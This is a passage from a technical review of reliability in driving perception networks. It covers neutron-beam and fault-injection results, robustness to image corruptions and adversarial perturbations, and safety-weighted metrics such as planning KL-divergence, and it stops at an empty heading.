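Beam time is scarce, so researchers usually test a small random set of images. Ahmadilivani and colleagues examined how the choice of images affects results for two transformer classifiers, ViT and Swin, on a GPU with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest class probabilities, then compared the 32 images with the smallest gaps, the 32 with the largest and two random sets.

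The low-confidence images had 7.79 times as many critical errors as the random ones. The average cross-section for low-confidence images was 8.23 × 10^−10 square centimetres, which corresponds to about 10.7 failures per billion hours at sea level, compared with about 1.9 for Swin and 0.7 for ViT on random images. The strictest automotive limit is ten failures per billion hours, so the same GPU could appear to meet or exceed it depending only on the test images.

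These rates are based on few errors. At the average fluence, they imply about 27 critical errors for each low-confidence set, but only about five for each random Swin set and two for each random ViT set. Such small counts may explain why the high-confidence images did worse than the random ones, with 2.19 times as many critical errors. They also make the ranking of the two networks doubtful. Swin had a higher failure rate than ViT on random images in the beam, but a lower one in a much larger software test.

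The effect of confidence is more certain, because the software test covered all the ImageNet validation images that the networks classified correctly. Faults changed the label in about half of the cases for images classified with the least confidence, but in 1.5 percent or less at the most favourable confidence level. This supports the prediction that faults mostly change decisions that were already close.

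How close a network's fault-free decisions are to changing also complicates comparisons between tasks. A researcher can test a classifier on easy images only, but almost every street scene gives a detector some doubtful boxes and a segmentation network some doubtful pixels along object edges. A comparison should report this closeness for each task.

### Automotive detectors and deployed chips

*Resiliency of automotive object detection networks on GPU architectures* (Lotfi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2019) studied object detectors for driving. Saxena, a co-author at NVIDIA, later presented what appears to be the same work in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (2021). The work combined neutron beam tests with the injection of permanent faults.

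Saxena concludes that unprotected detectors often suffer silent corruption, unlike classifiers, which tolerate transient errors well. With ECC enabled for both main and on-chip memory, the beam caused no silent corruption.

Seeing no errors with ECC on is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because the whole experiment equalled only about 2,000 years of natural exposure. Even if ECC had been on throughout, seeing no errors in that time would rule out only rates above about 170 failures per billion hours, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below ten would take about 34,000 years of natural exposure without an error, which the beam used in the 2022 tests could deliver in about 20 minutes. Those tests found silent corruption in YOLOv3 with ECC on, though on a different GPU, and more than a fifth of it was critical.

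Permanent faults are less common than transient ones but harder to stop with ECC, which misses some of them. Saxena puts their raw rate in the hundreds per billion hours, compared with tens of thousands for transient faults. In the injection tests, more than 60 percent of permanent faults in the weights affected the detector's output, compared with less than 1.8 percent of those in the input images. Saxena therefore recommends testing the chip whenever the driver starts or stops the car, and at regular intervals while driving.

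Vavelidou and colleagues report about one defective device per thousand in data centres. This figure counts machines regardless of which programs they run, so it can't show whether a detector on a bad chip would fail more often than a classifier. Records from chips in everyday use could in principle show which task fails most often, but operators would have to log which network was running and then process the same image again on a healthy chip.

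### Classifiers and detectors in the same beam

The 2022 beam tests included the classifier ResNet and two detectors on the same type of GPU, so they provide a direct check of Saxena's contrast between classification and detection. The table combines the beam-test results with Rech's figures for ResNet.

| Network | Critical share of silent errors, ECC off | Critical share of silent errors, ECC on |
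|---|---|---|
| ResNet (classifier) | 8% | 16% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv1 (detector) | 8% | 61% |

Without ECC, the classifier was no more resilient than the detectors by this measure. With ECC, the shares rose and differed more between networks. ECC corrects bit flips in memory, many of which were harmless, but not the blocks of errors that start in schedulers and other unprotected circuits. The detectors' higher shares suggest that these blocks do more damage in detectors than in the classifier, although ECC raised the share far more in YOLOv1 than in Faster R-CNN.

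A larger critical share doesn't necessarily mean more critical errors, because ECC also reduces the total. The earlier *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that ECC cut silent errors to 22 percent of their previous rate in ResNet, 13.6 percent in Faster R-CNN and 21 percent in YOLOv1. The later paper gives these percentages as the size of the reduction. The earlier wording is more plausible, since the later one would mean that ECC made critical errors six times as common in YOLOv1.

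Under the earlier interpretation, ECC reduced critical errors by a little over half in ResNet and by about a third in Faster R-CNN. Critical errors rose by 60 percent in YOLOv1, which may be partly chance, since protecting memory shouldn't create silent errors. ECC seems to have helped ResNet, the classifier, most, but three networks are too few to show that the task explains the difference.

The ranking also changes if failures are counted per hour. ResNet and Faster R-CNN had similar rates of silent corruption, both more than ten times that of YOLOv1. If that ratio also holds with ECC on, YOLOv1 had the fewest critical errors per hour of the three, even though a far larger share of its errors were critical. The networks ran in different software frameworks, and the researchers link the higher rates of ResNet and Faster R-CNN to the complexity of their frameworks.

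Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, removed some of these differences by testing two classifiers and two detectors on one type of small accelerator, all with 8-bit numbers and the same software. Errors were frequent, but most altered the results of convolutions only slightly and changed neither labels nor detections. Rech adds that 91 percent of the wrong values on this accelerator were off by one. Of the two detectors, SSD MobileDet was less reliable than SSD MobileNet V2.

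In software tests, single faults corrupted a detector's output at most a few times as often as they changed a classifier's label. Other differences were larger. Changing the fault pattern had an 8.66-fold effect in YOLOv3, simulating the circuit had an 11-fold effect for transformers, and two detectors in the same radiation beam differed more than tenfold. The software results therefore do not establish that detectors are generally more fragile than classifiers on real hardware. The evidence for segmentation is even weaker, because the most realistic results covered here come from error patterns injected in software.

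## Damaged and manipulated images

In this section, a network is robust if it keeps most of its score when the image is damaged or manipulated. Researchers have tested far more detectors and segmentation networks on such images than under hardware faults, and some of these tests use the same backbone for several tasks. The image tests are therefore the best available evidence on whether a robust classifier leads to a robust detector or segmentation network.

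### Two ways to spoil an image

Common corruptions are computer-generated imitations of everyday image damage. The standard set has 15 types in four groups:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness)
- digital damage (changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the set in 2019 to test ImageNet classifiers. Michaelis and colleagues applied it to object detectors the same year, and Kamann and Rother tested segmentation networks with similar corruptions in 2020. The corruptions don't depend on the network, so researchers can test all three kinds of network on the same foggy photograph.

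An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image that an attacker calculates in order to cause a mistake. The usual limit applies to each colour value separately. With a limit of 8/255, a value on the scale from 0 to 255 can move by at most 8, which is hard to see. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step:

new image = clip(current image + *α* × sign(gradient of the loss)).

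The loss measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient shows whether raising a colour value would increase or decrease the loss. The clip resets any value that passes the limit to the limit. If a value starts at 100, *α* is 2.55 and the gradient is always positive, the value reaches 107.65 after three steps. The fourth step would take it to 110.2, so the clip sets it to 108.

PGD needs full access to the network and searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error. A corruption test instead estimates how well the network performs on images with damage that was not designed to fool it.

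### Making the drops comparable

A loss of 10 points means more for a detector that starts at 36 than for a classifier that starts at 76. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, therefore divided the average score over the 15 corruptions by the score on clean images:

relative drop = 1 − (average corrupted score / clean score).

The table shows their results for a detector on COCO and a segmentation network on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes. Both networks started from the same ResNet-50 classifier. The researchers then fine-tuned each network, which means they trained it further on its new task. They used either ordinary images or images randomly distorted by a method called PRIME.

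| Network and fine-tuning | Clean score | Corrupted score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, ordinary | 36.42 | 28.30 | 22.29% |
| Detector, PRIME | 31.47 | 24.80 | 21.21% |
| Segmentation network, ordinary | 40.64 | 28.56 | 29.73% |
| Segmentation network, PRIME | 40.91 | 30.56 | 25.31% |

PRIME reduced the relative drop in both tasks, but the detector performed worse on both clean and corrupted images. A smaller relative drop is therefore an improvement only if the score on corrupted images does not fall.

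Dividing by the clean score corrects for different starting levels but not for different units. AP depends on how boxes rank by confidence, and mIoU can change little when small objects are missed, so a 22 percent drop in AP isn't equivalent to a 22 percent drop in mIoU. A safer comparison is whether the same backbones perform best in each task.

### Reusing a robust classifier

Yamada and Otani compared four ImageNet backbones: an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s that other researchers had made robust by altering the training images, and Swin-T, a small Swin Transformer without any special training for robustness. One of the robust ResNet-50s was trained with ANT, which adds noise, and the other with the combination DeepAug+AugMix. Swin-T is similar in size to ResNet-50 (28 million parameters, compared with 25 million) and produces feature maps at several resolutions, which suits detection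 and segmentation.

The researchers used each backbone in a Mask R-CNN detector and in a segmentation network called UPerNet. In one set of experiments, they froze the backbone and trained only the layers after it. The table shows the relative drops in percent, with detection before the slash and segmentation after it. The last column shows the average over all 15 corruption types.

| Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All types |
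|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36 / 49 | 44 / 29 | 21 / 17 | 18 / 26 | 29 / 29 |
| ANT | 22 / 18 | 39 / 23 | 18 / 13 | 16 / 26 | 24 / 20 |
| DeepAug+AugMix | 16 / 20 | 29 / 19 | 15 / 13 | 11 / 19 | 18 / 18 |
| Swin-T | 18 / 14 | 38 / 24 | 18 / 16 | 10 / 14 | 21 / 17 |

The robust ResNets kept much of their advantage over the ordinary ResNet in both tasks. Swin-T was slightly ahead of DeepAug+AugMix in segmentation and behind it in detection.

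The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 29 percent on average in both detection and segmentation, but blur did the most damage in detection and noise did the most in segmentation, even though the backbone weights were identical. Blur may hurt detection more because it hides small objects and makes it harder to place a box precisely. An engineer who knows only a backbone's average robustness as a classifier can't tell which weather or camera problem will matter most in a new task.

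Engineers rarely freeze the backbone, because fine-tuning the whole network usually gives a better clean score. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network, the order of the models changed. DeepAug+AugMix had the smallest drop on ImageNet, but Swin-T had the smallest in both detection and segmentation. The robust ResNets still did better than the ordinary ResNet.

The researchers propose that special training stores robustness in the weights, which fine-tuning overwrites, but fine-tuning does not change a transformer's structure. Their tests with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, support part of this explanation. Smaller steps lowered the clean score but also reduced the relative drop.

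Fine-tuning can remove robustness even when the task stays the same. After the four backbones were retrained to classify the small images of CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Much of the loss may therefore come from the new data and training rather than from the switch from classification to detection or segmentation.

The evidence that the transformer structure itself helps is suggestive but not conclusive. The study compares only two architectures, and the researchers trained the Swin networks with the settings from the original Swin paper but the ResNets mostly with a software library's defaults. Some of Swin-T's advantage could therefore come from its training.

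### Carrying over resistance to attacks

Adversarial training is the usual defence against attacks. It calculates an attack on the training images and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Yamada and Otani also tried four ResNet-50s trained this way, against attacks of different strengths. The one trained against the weakest attacks performed best on corrupted ImageNet images, but had the largest relative drop once they fine-tuned it for detection or segmentation.

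That experiment included fine-tuning on ordinary images. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) instead continued adversarial training while teaching the detector its new task. The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC under an attack on the object classes with a limit of 8/255.

| Backbone and fine-tuning | Clean images | Under attack |
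|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training throughout | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary backbone, adversarial fine-tuning | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust backbone, full learning rate | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust backbone, frozen | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust backbone, one-tenth learning rate | 69.7 | 32.2 |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone gave almost no advantage, but at one-tenth of that rate it raised the score under attack by more than half. With a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), it helped even at the full rate. The fine-tuning settings can therefore matter as much as whether engineers start with a robust classifier.

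Li, Chen and Hu also compared how the backbone and the rest of the detector affect resistance to attacks. On COCO, with changes to each pixel limited to 4/255, three very different detectors built on ResNet-50 scored between 25.2 and 27.7 AP50 under attack. Replacing the backbone with ConvNeXt-T, which resists attacks better as a classifier, raised all three to about 32. This is good evidence that a ranking of classifiers by resistance to attacks can carry over to detectors, at least when the detectors are also trained against attacks.

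The attacks also caused similar mistakes in all three detectors, mainly missed objects and false objects in the background. Qutub and colleagues found that flipped bits, by contrast, caused different mistakes in one-stage and two-stage detectors. The parts after the backbone seem to matter more when a fault creates an extreme value than when an attacker changes many pixels slightly.

Robust backbones help segmentation too. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) started from a robust ImageNet classifier and continued adversarial training on PASCAL VOC. Their network labelled 92.7 percent of pixels correctly on clean images and 71.7 percent when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The accuracy of an earlier adversarially trained network fell to zero under the same limit.

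### A benchmark of 137 networks

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests many more networks, but mostly ones without special training for robustness. It reports 2,052 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 4,087 evaluations of 61 detectors. The main results come from ADE20K for segmentation and COCO for detection.

The benchmark summarises each network with two worst-case measures:

- The Reliability Measure (ReM) is the lowest mIoU or mAP under any of the chosen attacks, each with 20 steps.
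- The Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) is the lowest mIoU or mAP under any corruption at a given severity, usually level 3 of 5.

"Reliability" here means performance under attack and has nothing to do with hardware faults.

A worst-case measure can rank networks differently from an average. Suppose one network scores 40 under 14 corruptions and 5 under a fifteenth, while another scores 20 under all 15. The first has a better average (37.7 compared with 20) but a worse GAM (5 compared with 20).

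As in earlier work on classifiers, networks with transformer backbones generally held up better on corrupted images in both tasks. ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional backbone, was an exception and did about as well as the transformers in detection. The result agrees with Yamada and Otani's and is based on far more designs, though the networks also differ in size and training.

Network size affected robustness less than the researchers expected from results in classification. Networks with more parameters were only moderately more robust, and the link was weaker still in segmentation. Mask2Former has far fewer parameters than InternImage but resisted attacks better.

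Yamada and Otani found a clearer benefit from size when they compared Swin Transformers. The larger ones usually had smaller drops, but the largest needed a bigger pretraining dataset to beat the medium one. The two results are compatible because size can help within one family of networks, while differences in design hide the effect in comparisons across many families.

### Different patterns in detection and segmentation

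The benchmark also tests whether networks that do well on one kind of image do well on another. For segmentation, it includes attacks with an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the combined size of all the pixel changes rather than the size of each one.

| Scores compared across networks | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted images | Some correlation | Strong correlation |
| Clean and attacked images | Strong for ℓ2 attacks | Weak or none |
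| Corrupted and attacked images | Positive but not strong for ℓ2 attacks | None |

The benchmark's summary describes all correlations in segmentation as strong, except those involving attacks that limit the change to each colour value, but its detailed discussion supports the more cautious wording in the table.

Even when clean and corrupted scores are strongly correlated, better detectors can lose as large a share of their score as worse ones. If one detector falls from 50 to 30 and another from 40 to 24, the better one stays ahead, but both have lost 40 percent. The correlation helps an engineer choose between two detectors, but not judge whether the chosen one will be good enough in fog.

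The contrast between the tasks may also come from differences in the tests. When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, almost every segmentation network failed completely, and scores that are all close to zero can't reveal a correlation. Segmentation showed a pattern only under ℓ2 attacks, for which no detector results were reported. Only the detectors' GAM includes "3D" corruptions, which use the distance to each part of the scene to imitate effects such as fog more realistically. A few of these, including two kinds of motion blur, reduced nearly every detector's GAM to a very low value.

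The experiment did not include classifiers, so every comparison with them relies on earlier studies. The study the researchers cite for the effect of size is about compressed classifiers and did not test small and large networks under the same attacks and corruptions. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence about trends within detection and within segmentation, but weaker evidence about how either differs from classification.

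Synthetic damage seems useful for ranking segmentation networks. Networks trained on Cityscapes were tested on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their average score over all 15 synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with their score on ACDC. Synthetic snow alone was also a good guide, but scores on synthetic fog and brightness correlated only weakly with the ACDC score. Engineers who want to predict performance in bad conditions should therefore use the whole set of corruptions. The correlation concerns the order of the networks, so the drop in performance on a real foggy road could still differ in size from the drop on synthetic images.

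### How hard the attacker tried

A model's score under attack can overstate its robustness if the attack is weak. Li, Chen and Hu retested a detector whose developers had reported an AP50 of 41.5 under attack. When they used smaller attack steps and kept the same limit on pixel changes, its AP50 fell to 0.7.

The robustness of segmentation networks is particularly easy to overestimate, because an attacker has to change the labels of 100,000 or more pixels at once. Attacks on classifiers usually try to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − *p*. In segmentation, the pixels that are already wrong therefore influence the attack most. A wrong pixel with *p* = 0.01 has an influence of 0.99, compared with 0.1 for a pixel that is still right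 with *p* = 0.9.

Croce and colleagues avoided this by using losses that give little or no weight to pixels that are already misclassified, and they combined three such attacks. In one test of their robust network, with a limit of 12/255, two earlier attacks reduced mIoU to 26.4 and 15.8 percent, while the combination reduced it to 5.5 percent. SemSegBench uses the two earlier attacks, so its scores probably overstate how well segmentation networks resist a determined attacker. DetecBench uses only general-purpose attacks so that the same method works on every design, and its scores may overstate the robustness of detectors for a similar reason.

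This problem also affects one of the closest comparisons between a classifier and a segmentation network. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2026) attacked both tasks on a single frozen DINOv2 backbone, using PASCAL VOC images and a perturbation limit of 3/255. Under PGD, classification accuracy fell from 94.89 percent to zero, while segmentation mIoU fell from 79.26 to 10.50 percent. The segmentation attack used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and a better attack might have removed this slight difference in robustness.

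Their defence worked about equally well in classification and segmentation. It reduces each colour to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and then blurs the image slightly, which breaks up the attacker's pattern. With three levels, and against the strongest attack tested, the classifier kept 84 percent of its original clean accuracy and the segmentation network kept 81 percent of its original mIoU. A defence that cleans the image before it reaches the backbone has a good chance of helping every task that uses the backbone. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence, and one who did could do more damage.

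### Foundation models and text prompts

DINOv2 is a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many purposes. Some newer ones accept prompts. For example, SAM 3, the latest version of the Segment Anything Model, can outline every object that matches a phrase such as "rider".

Tran and Shen (2026), in *ActiveSAM*, used SAM 3, with its weights unchanged, to label whole scenes. They compared their method with methods based on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text. The table shows the average mIoU over six datasets for their method and one of the CLIP-based methods, with corruptions at the highest severity.

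| Image damage | ActiveSAM (SAM 3) | Drop | CorrCLIP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | | 54.8 | |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5 | 26% | 16.0 | 71% |
| Motion blur | 54.5 | 17% | 35.2 | 36% |
| JPEG compression | 58.2 | 12% | 43.6 | 20% |
| Fog | 62.6 | 5% | 42.6 | 22% |

ActiveSAM's drops are small for such severe damage, although noise still reduced its mIoU on Cityscapes street scenes by about a third. Part of the gap may exist because SAM 3 learned to segment images directly, while CLIP learned to match whole images with text. The two methods also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

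The choice of prompt also affects the result. In *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of aerial and satellite images, prompts selected on clean images raised SAM 3's average mIoU on corrupted ones from 52.0 to 55.1 percent. The selected prompts did not restore thin structures hidden by the damage. The study measured the score under corruption but not the drop from the clean score, so these prompts may simply have improved SAM 3's results on all images, including clean ones.

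Fine-tuning can also make segmentation of medical images worse. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) found that SAM tends to break up or miss parts of a structure when the image is degraded. The paper recommends keeping the part of the model that extracts image features frozen by default. Adapting it lowered the overlap score on clean images from 0.620 to 0.470, with no overall gain on degraded ones.

These models perform well on fog and noise but are still vulnerable to attack. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), adding the same pattern to frames from many different videos cut the average mIoU of SAM 3-type models to below 5 percent under text prompts.

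One pattern may be able to do so much because SAM 3 estimates whether the named object is in the image before outlining it, and a low estimate suppresses the whole outline. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this estimate as a weak point that many different prompts share. Combining several prompts, retraining the final layers or smoothing the results over time did not restore the network without some drawback. Instead of having to change 100,000 pixel labels, an attacker can target one number per object class, as in a classifier. A bit flip that lowered this number would also erase every object of that class.

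### Damaged images and faulty hardware

If robustness to damaged or manipulated images also predicted resilience to hardware faults, engineers could use the large image benchmarks to choose a network that withstands both. There is reason to expect some connection, because a wide decision margin protects against any small error, whether it starts in the image or in the chip.

But most harmful hardware faults cause large errors. A network can learn to tolerate the slight shifts that a noisy image causes in its activations without gaining any protection against a value of 10^38. Range limits block such extreme values, but they let through the normal-looking values that fog or an attack produces.

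*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) treats an attacked image as a fault in the input. It concludes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults but still fail when the input changes slightly.

Few experiments have measured both robustness to attacks and tolerance of hardware faults, but they suggest that training against attacks can reduce fault tolerance. In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu and Pillai (2019) found that adversarial robustness lowered fault tolerance, which they attribute to overfitting, while adding noise during training raised fault tolerance. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with and without attacks, then set more and more of its weights to zero. The adversarially trained version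 began to lose accuracy sooner, and the gap became clear once more than 20 percent of the weights were faulty.

This is weak evidence about how a network in a car would perform. With 40 percent of the weights set to zero, the adversarially trained network had an average accuracy of 70 percent over five runs. The standard deviation was 31 points, which gives the average a standard error of about 14 points. The faults set a large share of the weights to zero, which is very different from a single bit flip. The experiment used a three-layer classifier, so it does not show how a detector or a segmentation network would respond.

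Transformers usually cope better than convolutional networks with corrupted images, but results are mixed on whether they also cope better with faults such as bit flips. Syed and colleagues found that transformer detectors were more resilient to bit flips than convolutional ones. In Tonetto and colleagues' tests of classifiers, transformers were more vulnerable on average, though the size of the difference depended heavily on how the faults were injected.

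Researchers could test this directly by injecting the same kinds of faults into the finished detectors and segmentation networks built on Yamada and Otani's four backbones and checking whether the order from the corruption tests holds. They should also inject faults while the networks process corrupted images. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that faults changed the label far more often when a classifier's confidence was low, and fog or noise is likely to lower any network's confidence. A fault that is harmless in clear weather could therefore make a detector miss a pedestrian in fog, even if the detector handles faults and fog well separately.

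## Measuring harm through driving decisions

An incorrect bounding box or pixel label causes harm only if the car acts on it. Several stages of software lie between a network's output and the brakes, and each can remove an error, pass it on or make it worse. Researchers have to follow errors through these stages to find out which perception measures correlate with harm.

### From the network's output to the brakes

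*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual stages of self-driving software. Neural networks first detect objects and lanes in the data from each sensor. Sensor fusion combines the results, so a laser scanner can make up for a camera's mistake. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames, so the software doesn't lose track of the object when the detector misses it once. The software predicts where each object will go and plans a path. Finally, a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands and smooths out sudden changes.

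Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 14² / (2 × 4) = 24.5 metres to stop. One pedestrian is standing on the pavement, 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. Another is standing in the car's lane, 40 metres ahead. If the car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide fills about 8,500 pixels at 10 metres but only about 530 at 40 metres.

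If a fault erases the near pedestrian for one frame, the image error is large but harmless. The tracker still keeps track of the pedestrian, and the car would have driven past anyway. If a fault erases the distant pedestrian for 1.5 seconds, longer than the tracker can track a pedestrian without detecting them, the image error is 16 times smaller. But the car travels 21 metres in that time and has 19 metres left to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

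Tracking also delays the car's reaction to new objects. In the simulated car that Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, the planner received an object only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. Such a rule removes false objects that last up to three frames, but at 10 frames per second it delays the reaction to a new pedestrian by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

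### Recorded drives and closed-loop simulation

Most perception benchmarks use recorded data, so the network's output has no effect on the next image. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the human driver in the recording still brakes, and the next frame shows the street from a safe distance. In closed-loop simulation, the car acts on the detector's output, and the simulator generates the next image from the car's new position.

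Errors can grow in a closed loop. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane gets an unfamiliar view, which can cause a larger error in the next frame. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the snowball effect in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The loop can also correct errors, because a pedestrian missed in one frame looks larger in later frames and the planner can still change course.

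Closed-loop tests are slow. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on a graphics card to test one detector, compared with about four minutes to compute its scores from logged data. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that use logged data to estimate how dangerous an error is.

### Weighting objects by danger

One approach gives dangerous objects more weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use three quantities for each object. These are its distance from the car now (*d*), the closest distance it will reach if both keep their present velocity (*r*), and the time until then (*t*). Each quantity *x* gets a score between 0 and 1,

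*κ*(*x*) = max(0, 1 − *x*² / *Z*²),

where *Z* is a limit that the engineer chooses for that quantity. The object's overall weight is

*κ* = 1 − (1 − *κ*_d) × (1 − *κ*_r) × (1 − *κ*_t).

The table applies the formula to the example, with limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds. It also includes a third pedestrian for comparison.

| Pedestrian | *κ*_d | *κ*_r | *κ*_t | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
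| 10 m ahead, on the pavement | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 40 m ahead, in the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40 m ahead, on the pavement | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

The formula gives full weight to anything exactly on a collision course, however far away it is. It gives nearly the same weight to the near pedestrian, whom the car will pass, and the distant one, whom it will hit. With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in one illustration, all three weights are above 0.99.

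The weights then replace the simple counts in precision and recall:

safety-weighted recall = predicted weights of the detected objects / true weights of all real objects

reliability-weighted precision = true weights of the detected objects / predicted weights of all detections, including false ones.

If the only pedestrians are the two on the pavement, ordinary recall is 0.5 whichever one the detector misses. Safety-weighted recall is 0.39 if it misses the near one and 0.61 if it misses the distant one. A weakness of safety-weighted recall is that its numerator uses predicted weights, so a detector can make up for a missed object by overestimating the danger of another. Critical average precision is the area under the curve of the two weighted measures.

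Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by how well they found cars in nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and tried 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the real car, 567 combinations gave a different ranking from ordinary AP. With a tolerance of 4 metres, 1,425 did. Some of these changes involved detectors with nearly equal scores. For example, the detector with the best AP (0.722) fell behind one with 0.717, but their weighted scores were 0.7895 and 0.7903. The study included no driving, so it can't show that choosing detectors by the new rankings would make driving safer.

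Other safety scores also differ sharply from ordinary ones in particular scenes. In *EPSM* (2025), a detector misses a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects, but the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car comes closer. In a lane detection example from *LSM* (2024), precision is about 100 percent even though the system detects too little of the road ahead for the car's speed. Both papers report that the two kinds of score agree in most scenes.

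*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. In the example, stopping for the pedestrian in the lane takes 2.5 m/s² of braking from 40 metres away. If the pedestrian goes undetected for 1.5 seconds, stopping takes 5.2 m/s², which is more than the car can manage. A score in m/s² has a direct physical meaning, unlike a weight of 0.99.

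### Comparing the car's plans

A second approach passes the detections to a planner and measures how much the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on more than a million recorded trajectories from nuScenes. From a map and two seconds of detections, it estimates how likely the car is to be in each 0.3-metre square at each moment over the next four seconds. Their planning KL-divergence (PKL) compares the estimate based on the real objects with the one based on the detector's output:

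PKL = Σ over future moments of Σ over squares of *P* × ln(*P* / *Q*),

where *P* is the probability of a square given the real objects and *Q* is its probability given the detections. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner considers only one future moment and two possible positions, one for a car that brakes and one for a car that drives on. With the distant pedestrian in the lane, the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses that pedestrian, the probability falls to 0.1, and PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. Missing the near pedestrian on the pavement affects the plan much less. If it lowers the probability of braking from 0.10 to 0.05, PKL is only 0.02. In this example, PKL separates the two pedestrians far better than the criticality weights do.

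In tests on nuScenes, PKL penalised missed vehicles more if they were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to. The error it penalised most in a leading detector was a false object directly in front of the car. Several false pedestrians beside a car waiting at a traffic light had little effect on the score. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found a similar effect of context. One detector's mAP was about 0.5 both when the car was stationary and when it was moving very slowly, but its PKL was ten times as high when the car was moving.

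Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) ranked the two sets differently. NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. In 79 percent of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL ranked as worse. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and people's impressions of short animations are not evidence about collisions.

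A larger change of plan doesn't always mean more harm. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, which does little harm. In another case, a perception error moves the car only slightly to one side, but that is enough to make it hit a real cone.

Their measure, TIP, therefore uses the planner's own estimate of how good each action is, which they call its utility. If *a** is the best action in the real situation, TIP finds the alternative *a* that gains most on it because of the error:

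TIP = min over *a* of [*EU*_perceived(*a**) − *EU*_perceived(*a*)] − [*EU*_real(*a**) − *EU*_real(*a*)],

where *EU* is the expected utility. Suppose a cone stands at the edge of the road, but the detector places it in the car's path. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the path is clear and −10 if the car would hit the cone, while hard braking always has a utility of −5. In reality, driving on is better by 5. Given the detector's output, it is worse by 5, so TIP is −10. If the detector had misplaced the cone but kept it off the path, TIP would be 0.

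Li and Yang asked ten drivers which perception error was worse in 258 pairs of scenarios that measures ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP over NDS in 82 percent of comparisons, but with TIP over PKL in only 61 percent.

### Dependence on the planner

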